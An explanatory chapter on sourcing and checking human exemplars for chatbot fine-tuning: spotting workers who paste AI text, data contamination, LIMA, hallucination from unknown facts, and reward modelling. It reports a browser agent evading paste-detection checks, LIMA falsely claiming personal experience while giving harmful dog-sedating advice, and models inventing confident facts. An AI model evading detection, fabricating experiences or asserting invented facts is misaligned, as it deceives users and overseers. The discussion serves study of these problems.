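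When few writers cheat, a large share of the people flagged by even a fairly accurate check can be innocent. Suppose 80 of 1,000 writers use AI, and a check catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 64 AI users and 46 honest writers, so more than two in five of those flagged will be innocent. If 300 of the 1,000 use AI, the same check will flag 240 AI users and 35 honest writers, and only about one in eight will be innocent. This is a good reason to look for several signs before dismissing anyone. It also makes the rule against explaining suspicions harder to defend, because honest writers can't answer an accusation if they don't know what it is based on.

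Records of how someone wrote a text are usually stronger evidence of authorship than the text itself. Xu and Malkin flagged survey respondents who copied the survey's text and then pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, and those who pasted something for every open question. One respondent pasted "Ask ChatGPT", a label from the chatbot's interface, and deleted it before submitting.

The same rule would catch many honest exemplar writers, because many people draft in a word processor. A data firm can avoid this by giving writers an editor that saves their drafts and asking them to write only there. Writers can still cheat by retyping a chatbot's answer, and software can now do the typing. When Xu and Malkin tested AI agents that operate a web browser, Claude's agent filled in forms without triggering any paste events. It didn't trigger ordinary keyboard events either, which was a clue,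 but an agent could hide this by simulating them.

A short conversation would help with doubtful cases. The reviewer could ask the writer of the tenant answer why it gives no deadline, or what they would change if the tenant had moved out two years ago. Someone who made those decisions can usually explain them. These conversations take time, but a firm could hold them for a random sample of answers as well as for suspicious ones, so that an invitation isn't an accusation.

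Efforts to prevent AI use have had mixed results. In a second experiment with 720 people on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues directly asked some workers not to use AI and showed them the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Estimated AI use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. However, workers who were asked directly included fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries, so some of the text that was more likely to be human-written was also less informative.

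Blocking copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% of responses were of very low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Writers with too little time will find some way to do less work. Paying them for enough hours would reduce the temptation and probably improve the honest answers too.

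### Checking ratings

A choice between two answers contains no prose to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a way to check such choices without knowing which ones are correct. The developer gives the same pairs of answers to several workers and also asks a chatbot to choose. It then sorts the pairs by the chatbot's choice and gives each worker a score within each group. For simple two-way choices, the score is

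$$s = P(\text{agree with a colleague on the same pair}) - P(\text{agree across two different pairs})$$

The subtraction removes agreement that doesn't depend on the particular answers. For example, among pairs where the chatbot prefers the first answer, careful workers might prefer the first answer 60% of the time, and two careful workers might agree on the same pair 75% of the time. Their choices on two different pairs would match by chance 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), so a careful worker would score $0.75 - 0.52 = 0.23$.

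A worker who copies the chatbot always picks the first answer in this group. That matches a careful colleague's choice 60% of the time, whether the two judge the same pair or different pairs, so the score is zero. Choosing at random also gives zero. Someone like Cox's saboteur, who reliably picked the answer that careful workers would reject, would agree with them 25% of the time when judging the same pair and 48% when judging different pairs, for a score of −0.23.

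Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheats, and it was more reliable across mixed groups of workers than the alternatives they tried. It works best if the cheats are using the developer's chatbot. It can miss a worker who forms an honest opinion and then deliberately blends it with the chatbot's. An honest person with unusual taste will also disagree with colleagues, so a low score isn't proof of cheating. A developer may need that person's ratings most if the other workers all like the same kind of answer.

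### What hidden model text does to the exemplars

Undetected model text brings its source's habits into the training data. Let $c$ be the share of exemplars that a chatbot secretly wrote, $h_w$ the share of genuinely human answers with a certain habit, and $h_m$ the share of the chatbot's answers with it. The habit's overall frequency is

$$h = (1-c)\,h_w + c\,h_m$$

If human writers open 10% of their answers with sympathy and a chatbot opens 90% of its answers that way, then 26% of the exemplars will open with sympathy when the chatbot has secretly written a fifth of them. A model that imitates these exemplars well will open with sympathy more than twice as often as the human writers did. The developer may then rewrite the guideline to discourage sympathy, but this will help little if the writers are pasting the guideline into the same chatbot.

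Suspected AI answers also tend to be less varied. Xu and Malkin compared answers to a question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The suspected AI answers had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the others. Yet they were more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.535, against 0.347 for the others, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Veselovsky and colleagues found the same pattern in the Prolific summaries. Those that looked machine-written scored 45.6% on a measure of sameness, compared with 27.1% for the rest.

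When experts get their answers from a chatbot, this can hide the disagreements that a developer pays several experts to uncover. If three housing advisers independently ask the same chatbot what the tenant should do, their answers will probably recommend the same first step. The developer will see a consensus and may write it into the guideline.

Errors spread in a similar way. Human writers who don't know the deposit deadline may leave it out, look it up or guess, and their guesses will vary. A chatbot that has wrongly learned that the deadline is 30 days may repeat the mistake in every answer it writes. Reviewers who compare those exemplars will find them consistent, and if the developer also tests its model against them, the same mistake will be scored as correct.

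Still, text that workers secretly take from a chatbot isn't always worse. In the Prolific experiment, the summaries that looked machine-written preserved 40.1% of the abstract's key terms, and the others 31.2%. Developers deliberately train on huge amounts of model-written text, as Tülu 3's developers did, although researchers worry about "model collapse", in which models get worse as they train on the output of other models. These developers can choose a strong model, keep a record of its answers and throw out the bad ones. When a contractor secretly submits a chatbot's answer, the developer can't even find out which chatbot wrote it.

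### Llama 2 and the shift to comparing

For Llama 2, a family of models released in 2023, Meta set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and trained on a smaller number that it had commissioned from data vendors (*Llama 2*, 2023). The results improved notably, and Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 of these examples.

The company had also checked 180 of them by hand against answers from the model it had trained. The researchers were surprised to find that the model's answers were "often competitive" with the human-written ones, and decided to put more of their effort into collecting comparisons of model answers. They eventually collected more than 1.4 million, in weekly batches, so that people were always judging answers from recent versions of the model.

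The paper gives no tally for the 180 examples, so it's unclear whether "often" means a third of the time or most of it. The check doesn't show that Meta could have skipped the human writing, because the model had learned from the human exemplars before it started to match them. It does suggest that, at some point, another answer from the same vendors would have taught the model very little. Quality also varied enough between vendors to markedly affect the trained models, so better writers might have stayed ahead of the model for longer.

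Meta then had the model write several answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best one, and trained the model to imitate it. The paper calls these selected answers the "new gold standard". People didn't write them but still influenced them, because the reward model was trained on people's choices between answers.

### Human questions with model answers

Who writes the prompt also matters. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) took 453,889 opening messages that people had sent to chatbots, discarded the original replies, and had either Llama 3.1 405B or Gemma 2 27B write new ones. They then trained smaller base models on the resulting pairs and compared them with models trained on Magpie, a group of datasets in which a chatbot wrote both the questions and the answers.

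The test was MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations in which GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10. In the best-controlled comparisons, the same model wrote all the answers, the number of examples was equal, and only the source of the questions differed. With 49,052 examples answered by Llama 3.1 405B, a small Llama model scored 6.20 after training on human questions and 5.61 after training on Magpie's. With 200,000 examples answered by Gemma, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82.

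Changing the answers made an even bigger difference. The original answers dated from 2023 and came from 25 models. The small Llama model scored 4.15 when trained on the best of them and 6.82 when trained on the full set of new answers from Llama 3.1 405B. A contractor who secretly pastes answers from an old or weak chatbot could therefore do much more damage than a developer who openly uses a strong one.

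Human questions didn't always give better results. OLMo 2 13B, another of the base models, scored 6.49 after training on the new dataset and 6.85 after training on the strongest version of Magpie, which included longer conversations. The experiment supports using real people's questions, but it can't settle whether people would have written better answers, because a model wrote every answer in both datasets. Even with human answers to compare, GPT-4 might not be the fairest judge.

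Ma and colleagues also translated the questions into Japanese and had the models answer in that language. The models they trained became much better at following Japanese instructions, but still did poorly on questions that depended on knowledge of Japanese culture. Using local writers for such questions would be sensible, though the experiment didn't test whether this would close the gap.

### Physicians against models

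OpenAI has tested whether experts can still improve on a model's answers. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations the company built with 262 doctors from 60 countries. The doctors wrote criteria for good replies, and GPT-4.1 checks each reply against them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1's judgments agreed with doctors' about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

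Doctors improved the answers of September 2024 models by editing them, while doctors who wrote without help scored lowest. By April 2025, editing no longer gave doctors an advantage. Unedited answers from OpenAI's newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, matched or exceeded the doctors' answers on all five qualities the test measures, including accuracy and completeness.

OpenAI points out that doctors don't normally write chatbot replies. A reply that covers 15 points tends to score well on a checklist, while a doctor who writes three careful sentences may lose marks for leaving out things the patient doesn't need. But chatbot replies are what a developer who commissions exemplars wants, so the result is still relevant and strengthens the case for pairing specialists with editors.

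A harder benchmark followed in 2026. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), it uses tasks from clinicians' own work, and at least three physicians checked each example. OpenAI deliberately favoured examples that were difficult for its recent models, and in about a third of the examples physicians were trying to make the model fail. The paper's abstract on the website Wizwand states that the physicians who wrote the human answers each worked in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access.

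Physicians scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0, according to TokenFeed's *AI beats doctors at their own jobs doctors provided the benchmark*. OpenAI had chosen tasks that were hard for its own models, so the choice of tasks can't easily explain the lead. The grading checklists may still favour a chatbot's thoroughness. Even so, a developer would now struggle to justify collecting thousands of physician-written answers to ordinary medical questions on the grounds that they are better than a model's.

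In both tests, physicians wrote the criteria and settled disagreements about them. In the second, they also looked for ways to make the models fail. Their judgment mattered as much as before, but they used it mostly to decide what a good answer should contain.

### Choosing a writer for each task

The simplest argument for model writers is cost. At Mercor's claimed average of $86 an hour, an exemplar that takes three hours costs $258, so 10,000 cost about $2.6 million before review and the firm's fee. Manning's *Instruction Fine-tuning* puts the useful size of a general imitation dataset at around a million prompts, with diminishing returns after that, and notes that large model-written datasets now dominate many tasks. A million human-written exemplars would cost $258 million at the same rate, which few developers could afford.

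Models are also more consistent, and their answers are quicker to replace. If the developer decides that answers should no longer open with sympathy, it can regenerate a million of them over a weekend, while a hundred writers would need new instructions and weeks of review. A strong model usually writes better text than a tired contractor when rewriting, summarising or answering common questions. In programming, authorship matters little because the developer can run the code and discard answers that fail.

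Human writers are most useful when the developer wants something that existing models don't do. A model can't write exemplar answers for handling a suicidal user under a policy that nobody has written down yet. OpenAI had clinicians write ideal responses for its mental health work in 2025, several months after its models outscored doctors on HealthBench. Much professional knowledge is also never published online, such as which letters tend to get a local landlord to return a deposit.

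Another reason to pay human writers is that their answers provide an independent test. A model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's blind spots, and a developer who tests with answers from the same source may never notice them. Even a company that trains entirely on model-written answers should therefore commission some human-written ones for testing and keep them out of the training data. Testing needs fewer answers than training, so the company can check their authorship properly.

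Human writers can also be accountable. A housing lawyer can explain why they advised a tenant to wait before going to court, correct the answer when the law changes, and put their name to it. A model can also produce an explanation, but it has no professional licence that could be revoked. To hold writers accountable, the developer needs to record who wrote each answer and be able to contact them after the project ends.

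For most subjects, it makes sense to use both human and model writers. In the tenant's case, real users would supply the questions, and a few housing advisers would write perhaps 200 answers and the reasons behind them. A strong model could then follow those examples to answer thousands of similar questions. The advisers would check a sample, along with every answer that states a deadline or recommends going to court. They should write their own 200 before seeing the model's attempts, or they may correct only the model's wording and not its choice of advice.

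A developer who is unsure which to use can run a small test first. The developer collects a human answer and a model answer to each of 180 prompts, hides who wrote them, and has other experts choose the better one. If the two sources are equally good, the human answers will win between about 43% and 57% of the time in 19 tests out of 20. If the human answers win 65% of the time, that is a good reason to keep paying the writers. If they win only 35%, the writers would probably be more useful as judges. The developer should test each kind of task separately, because a model that writes better summaries than the housing advisers may still give worse advice about deposits.

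## Training the model to imitate the answers

Commissioning and checking exemplars can take months, but training a model to imitate them may take only minutes. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 407*, a worked example for users of the company's training service, trains a base model with 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on the human-written No Robots collection in under 20 minutes. Even a run this short requires several decisions, and some of them affect what the chatbot will later say with confidence.

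### Laying out the conversation

A base model reads one long stream of text, so the developer must mark who wrote what. A chat template does this with special markers that open and close each message. Lambert lists three usual roles: the system, for the developer's standing instructions; the user, for the person typing; and the assistant, for the model. In the tenant's example, one marker opens the user's turn, her two sentences follow, and another marker closes it. A third marker opens the assistant's turn, the exemplar follows, and a closing marker ends it.

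When someone uses the finished chatbot, software supplies everything up to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model writes from there until it produces the closing marker, so it has to learn to produce that marker as well as the answer. In Thinking Machines' sample output, the base model, before this training, gives sensible advice about learning a programming language, then writes a follow-up question as the user and starts answering it.

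The developer computes the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, only on the answer's tokens. The model still reads the prompt but isn't trained to write user messages. In longer conversations, the developer can include every assistant message in the loss or only the last one. Including only the last makes sense if the earlier replies came from a weaker chatbot and serve only as context.

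### The loss on three tokens

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, cross-entropy. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the average loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where the logarithm is natural. A token that the model considered certain adds nothing, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Suppose an exemplar for the tenant begins "Write to him", and treat each word as one token.

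| Token | Probability before training | Loss | Upward push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| to | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| him | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |

The losses total 3.22 and average 1.07, with "him" accounting for 72% of the total. The last column shows how these losses become an update. At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the exemplar's token has probability $p$, training raises its score in proportion to $1-p$ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability, so the least expected exemplar token contributes most to the update.

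The largest correction in this example concerns a choice of words that makes no difference to the tenant. The model probably gave the highest probability to "your", as in "Write to your landlord", which is the same advice. If that probability was 0.85, "your" receives nearly all of the downward push.

### What the loss leaves out

Some tokens matter far more than others, but cross-entropy measures only how unexpected a token was, not the consequences of getting it wrong. "You can stop paying rent" and "You can't stop paying rent" differ by one word, and a tenant given the wrong sentence could be evicted. Yet if the model already gives the right word a probability of 0.6, the loss on that word is 0.51, less than a quarter of the loss on "him".

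The loss also penalizes every wording except the exemplar's. In an essay on why chatbots need reinforcement learning, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) calls this the most intuitive objection to imitation but not a very convincing one, because imitation works well in practice. One likely reason it works is that wording varies across exemplars, so a model trained on thousands of them still gives some probability to both "him" and "your landlord".

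Goldberg takes the lack of negative feedback more seriously. In ordinary SFT, a developer can do nothing with a bad draft, such as the leaflet full of exclamation marks, except leave it out. Training lowers the probability of everything the writer didn't write, but it doesn't distinguish a harmless synonym from an invented deadline. Goldberg also argues from learning theory that a careless teacher who only gives examples can mislead a learner by omitting important cases, whereas a learner who can try an answer and be told it is wrong will discover the mistake. If no exemplar involves a tenant who owes rent, the model may give such a tenant the standard advice about deposits, and nothing in SFT will correct it.

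### Learning rate, passes and checkpoints

After computing the loss on a batch of examples, the training software changes the parameters $\theta$ a little in the direction that reduces it. In its simplest form, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta$ is too small, the model still rambles like a base model at the end of training. If it is too large, the model overfits, which means that it learns the particular exemplars instead of the general habit. Lambert recommends a rate 10 to 100 times smaller than in pretraining. OLMo 2, an open family of models, used a peak of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT, with 256 prompts in each SFT batch. Its successor Olmo 3 used five to eight times that SFT rate, partly because it packed several examples into each training sequence, which makes each update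 less noisy. Thinking Machines uses $2 \times 10^{-4}$, but with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

The number of passes over the data also varies. Thinking Machines makes one pass over No Robots. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made 15 passes over just 1,000 examples. InstructGPT's developers also found extra passes worthwhile despite overfitting.

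The loss on exemplars kept out of training is a poor guide to when to stop. In Thinking Machines' run, it falls from about 1.99 to 1.92 in the first 20 updates. That raises the typical probability of a token only from 13.7% to 14.7%, but it makes a typical 100-token exemplar about 1,100 times more probable. Later in training, the loss can become misleading. As Zhou and colleagues kept training, the loss on 2,000 unseen forum answers rose, normally a sign of overfitting, but ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers also rose. This may be partly because a model that becomes more certain of its own phrasing has a much higher loss when a person's answer uses different words.

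Zhou and colleagues therefore saved copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and chose one by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes, based on answers to 50 spare prompts. Larger teams usually try several learning rates and pick the checkpoint that does best on tests. The tests have to include factual accuracy, because a checkpoint can sound better while getting facts wrong more often.

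### LIMA and its thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know how much of a chatbot's ability comes from fine-tuning. They collected 400 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 stories from Reddit. They wrote another 200 answers in a uniform, helpful tone and took 50 examples from an existing set of language tasks. They trained LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, to imitate all of these examples, without reinforcement learning.

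Crowd workers compared the result, LIMA, with the versions of other chatbots available in April 2023, using 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. GPT-4 still won outright in most of its comparisons, but LIMA's performance was impressive for a model trained on a tiny fraction of the number of examples used for the others.

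Smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's ratings of its output didn't improve. Filtering the answers for quality and style raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 multi-turn conversations to LIMA's training data, hardly enough to teach the model how conversation works, raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

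Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" to explain this: a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use when answering users. If so, a developer needs only a small number of exemplars, and their tone and layout matter more than the facts in them.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

The main objection is that LIMA's judges were mostly rating style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of the Llama 3 8B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. The LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the maths-trained copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy on 84.4% of the problems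 and the maths-trained copy on 0.24%. On trivia questions that take two steps to answer, GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added more. Accuracy roughly followed a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task, so every doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by the same factor. All three authors worked at Scale AI, which sells training data and benefits if developers believe they need more of it. Still, a maths problem has a right answer whoever is counting.

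This result doesn't settle where the ability came from. A thousand worked solutions are very little data, so a model that gets 46.5% of the problems right after training on them must have learned most of its arithmetic earlier. The two sides were partly arguing over what "knowledge" and "capabilities" mean.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced those words with something measurable. They ask for the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on a task when it has access to the model:

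$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $P$ the program. Any examples, prompt or new parameters that the program uses count towards its length. The hypothesis is that, given a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many otherwise complex tasks.

Nobody can compute the minimum program size, but the size of any program that works is an upper limit. The pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a long paragraph, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program the size of one ordinary image file raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs barely improved on that.

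The new definition answers Raghavendra and colleagues by including the target score in the claim. Getting a model to 72% may take very little information even if getting it to 95% takes a lot. This answer is convincing, but it makes the hypothesis weaker than the one people took from LIMA, because it no longer implies that a developer can stop at 1,000 exemplars. A short program can also contain more than style. The sentence "never state a deadline before you know the location" is less than 100 bytes long and could change the advice in thousands of answers.

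Other recent work supports a similar division. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier comparisons of models before and after SFT, which found that the probabilities of stylistic tokens changed most. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that SFT needed only a few examples of the required form, and that reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. That experiment used a model with only a billion parameters and tasks with checkable answers, so it offers limited guidance on advice to tenants. A developer can reasonably expect a few hundred consistent exemplars to teach a model much of the desired layout and tone, but skills such as maths are likely to need more.

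### How a true answer can teach invention

If SFT adds little knowledge, an exemplar containing a fact the model doesn't have can teach it to make up facts. Suppose the tenant says she lives in a small jurisdiction, and the writer, a local housing lawyer, answers that the landlord has 21 days to return the deposit. A reviewer confirms the figure, and the answer breaks no rule in the guideline. But the base model has never seen the figure, so it can't learn to recall it. Training can instead teach it to give a confident number when a user asks about a deadline and names a place, and it may make up a number for the next tenant, who lives in another jurisdiction.

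Researchers call such confident falsehoods hallucinations. Leo Gao had described the underlying problem by 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. People who have information the model lacks seldom stop to ask or check, so a model that imitates them seldom stops either. Gao stressed that this "fails silently", because the model guesses the missing information and continues as if it had it. Conversely, if the writer has less information than the model, the model learns to ask for information it doesn't need.

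John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought the argument to a wider audience in an April 2023 lecture, which Berkeley News released as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. In The Decoder's summary, Schulman pictured the model as containing a web of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a procedure for turning those facts into answers. If the web already contains the genre of *Star Wars*, an exemplar that answers "sci-fi" teaches the model to use that fact, but if the web lacks the name of the film about Han Solo, an exemplar that answers "Solo" teaches it to guess. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model imitates a larger one, which is a concern for developers who use model-written exemplars.

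Goldberg's essay presents this as a dilemma. When the model doesn't know an exemplar's answer, it may memorise that answer, which does little good. Or it may generalise, as the developer wants, and learn to make things up. Goldberg concluded that developers must use reinforcement learning for factual questions, because nobody knows what a model knows or can choose exemplars that avoid the problem. The dilemma is persuasive, but the conclusion is too strong, since a developer can at least estimate what a model knows by asking it questions.

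### Testing the argument

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this on a large scale. They took short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model each one 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt. They labelled a fact Unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and divided the rest, the Known facts, by how reliably the model produced them. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in any of the datasets.

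The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the Known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at its best point, after five to ten passes, the model had learned few of the Unknown facts, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. The harm came with longer training. A simple equation described it well:

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole dataset. If half the dataset is Unknown and the model learns all of that half, the predicted cost is about 4.2 percentage points. In the actual run with such a dataset, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

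The most worrying result was that training only on Unknown facts, even though they were true, damaged the model's answers about familiar ones. At first the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions that it had reliably answered before fine-tuning, but this fell to 55.8% after 50 passes. The damage extended to other kinds of question, so learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming founders.

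The model did best overall, at 43.6%, after training on facts it sometimes got right, compared with 40.5% after training on facts it always got right. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning teaches more than style, because the choice of training facts affects how well the model uses what it already knows.

The experiment used only one model and answers of a few words, whereas an exemplar for a tenant may mix a dozen familiar facts with one obscure one. It also measured hallucination by the drop in accuracy, but a wrong answer could come from forgetting instead of a learned habit of guessing. Still, long training on Known facts did little harm, so the number of passes can't fully explain the drop.

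*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) recounts two findings from later studies that suggest how the damage spreads. When a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, its reply resembles the replies it was trained to give about unknown facts. After a model learns a new fact, the words of that fact also become more probable in unrelated contexts. If these findings carry over to longer answers, the lawyer's "21 days" could turn up in advice to tenants in places where the deadline is different.

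### Fitting the answers to the model

The most direct remedy is to keep exemplars within what the base model knows. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 already aligned their fine-tuning examples with the model's pretraining knowledge. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this for longer answers, using Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. One of their own methods, Evidence Rewrite, checks text generated by the base model against outside evidence. Another, Recall Rewrite, keeps a claim only if the base model can recall it consistently. Matching the answers to the model's knowledge could reduce false statements while mostly preserving its other abilities, and Recall Rewrite gave the largest gains in accuracy.

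A developer may have paid the housing lawyer because the lawyer knows things that aren't online, but the safest exemplar leaves those things out. It can keep the lawyer's judgment about what to do first, since that doesn't depend on an obscure figure. The figure can go in a document that the chatbot looks up when a tenant asks. Raghavendra and colleagues tested something similar with 100 news events from after a model's pretraining data ended. They used a model already trained to reason in steps and asked questions that required combining the news with another fact. The model answered 55% correctly after fine-tuning on the events and 71% when the prompt included the relevant event. However, the researchers always supplied the right event, and a real search would sometimes miss it.

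The developer can also keep the question and change the answer. Gekhman and colleagues took the dataset that was half Unknown and replaced every Unknown answer with "I don't know". Multiplying their accuracy figures by the share of questions that the model answered gives these results for all test questions:

| Training answer for Unknown facts | Passes | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
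| The true answer | Best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the best stopping point, the model gave about 7 fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That tradeoff is excellent for questions about legal deadlines, where a wrong answer can do serious harm, but it would be poor for a pub quiz, where a wrong answer does little.

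These exemplars need care because they are based on what one model can answer. A newer base model may give the right deadline, and training it on last year's "I don't know" would teach it to withhold a correct answer. The developer therefore has to test the questions again whenever the base model changes. It is also more useful to tell the tenant "I'm not sure of the deadline there, but the local housing office can confirm it" than to give her a bare "I don't know".

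Schulman thought exemplars could show a model how to express doubt, question a false premise or admit a mistake, but he wanted to use reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. The experiment suggests that imitation can partly teach a model when, provided the developer first measures what the model knows, though more than a fifth of the answers were still wrong. Goldberg warns that a model may instead start saying it doesn't know far too often.

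### Signs of trouble

Confident errors are hard to spot when skimming because they look like good answers. One test is to ask for the deposit deadline in a town that doesn't exist. Another is to ask the same real question 20 times with some randomness switched on. If the answers vary between 14, 30 and 21 days but are all worded with equal confidence, the model is guessing. The developer should also test each checkpoint on a set of questions that the base model reliably answered. A fall in that score suggests that SFT is damaging the model's existing knowledge, and the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint or look for unfamiliar facts in the exemplars.

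Copied phrases are easier to find, because the developer can search the model's answers for long runs of words that also appear in the exemplars and count how often different prompts get the same opening. Lambert warns that too high a learning rate can produce "template-shaped slop", text that has the form of an answer but little content. Some habits come directly from the guideline. Zhou and colleagues began many of their own answers by acknowledging the question, and LIMA's reply to a parent whose six-year-old was bored by other children begins with "That's great that your daughter is so smart!"

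A model can also learn to claim a writer's personal experiences as its own. When someone asked LIMA what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA replied, "I have used Benadryl to quiet dogs before." The reply is bad advice, and it claims an experience that no chatbot has had. Zhou and colleagues had removed first-person answers from the Stack Exchange data, so the first-person voice may have come from another source or from pretraining. Searching the exemplars and the model's output for phrases such as "I have used" and "in my experience" would catch many of these claims.

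When a model's answers are all about the same length, the cause is usually how the developer chose the exemplars. For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues kept Stack Exchange answers only if they had between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, so even the simplest question there got several paragraphs. LIMA's wikiHow articles averaged 1,811 tokens, in reply to prompts of about 12 tokens. They were a fifth of the examples but about half of the answer text, and long answers carry extra weight when a developer averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch. A simple check is to ask the new model for the boiling point of water, a letter to a landlord and a week's travel plan. If all three answers run to 400 words, the training set needs more short answers.

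## Reinforcement from human comparisons after imitation

A model that has imitated the exemplars can write many different answers to the tenant, some better than others. For InstructGPT, OpenAI added a stage that uses these differences in quality, which SFT can't do, by training the model with people's rankings of its own answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already used this method to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the much wider range of requests from OpenAI's customers.

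### The labelers and their exemplars

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. To screen candidates, it had them flag sensitive text, rank model answers and write exemplars for a few delicate prompts. It looked for about 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the exemplars. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it also asked candidates which cultural groups and topics they could judge sensitive speech about.

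The imitation stage used exemplar answers to about 13,000 prompts, and they were mostly short. The median answer was 18 tokens long for labelers' own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts, so a four-sentence reply to the tenant would have been longer than most. OpenAI also made several training examples from a single instruction by varying the sample questions and answers in the prompt, which meant the labelers needed fewer than 13,000 separate ideas.

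The loss on held-out exemplars started to rise after one pass over the data. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes anyway, because labelers' ratings kept improving. They picked the final SFT model by its reward model scores, which predicted those ratings better than the loss did.

### From rankings to a score

For each of 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers. Four answers give 6 pairs to learn from and nine give 36. If $y_w$ is the answer that the labeler ranked higher and $y_l$ is the other one, the loss for the pair is

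$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to a reply that suggests a letter and asks where the tenant lives, and 0.2 to a reply that states a 30-day limit. The gap is 1.0 and $\sigma(1.0)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will prefer the first reply. If the labeler does, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler prefers the other reply, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the scores is almost three times as strong.

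Only the gap matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction and the same loss.

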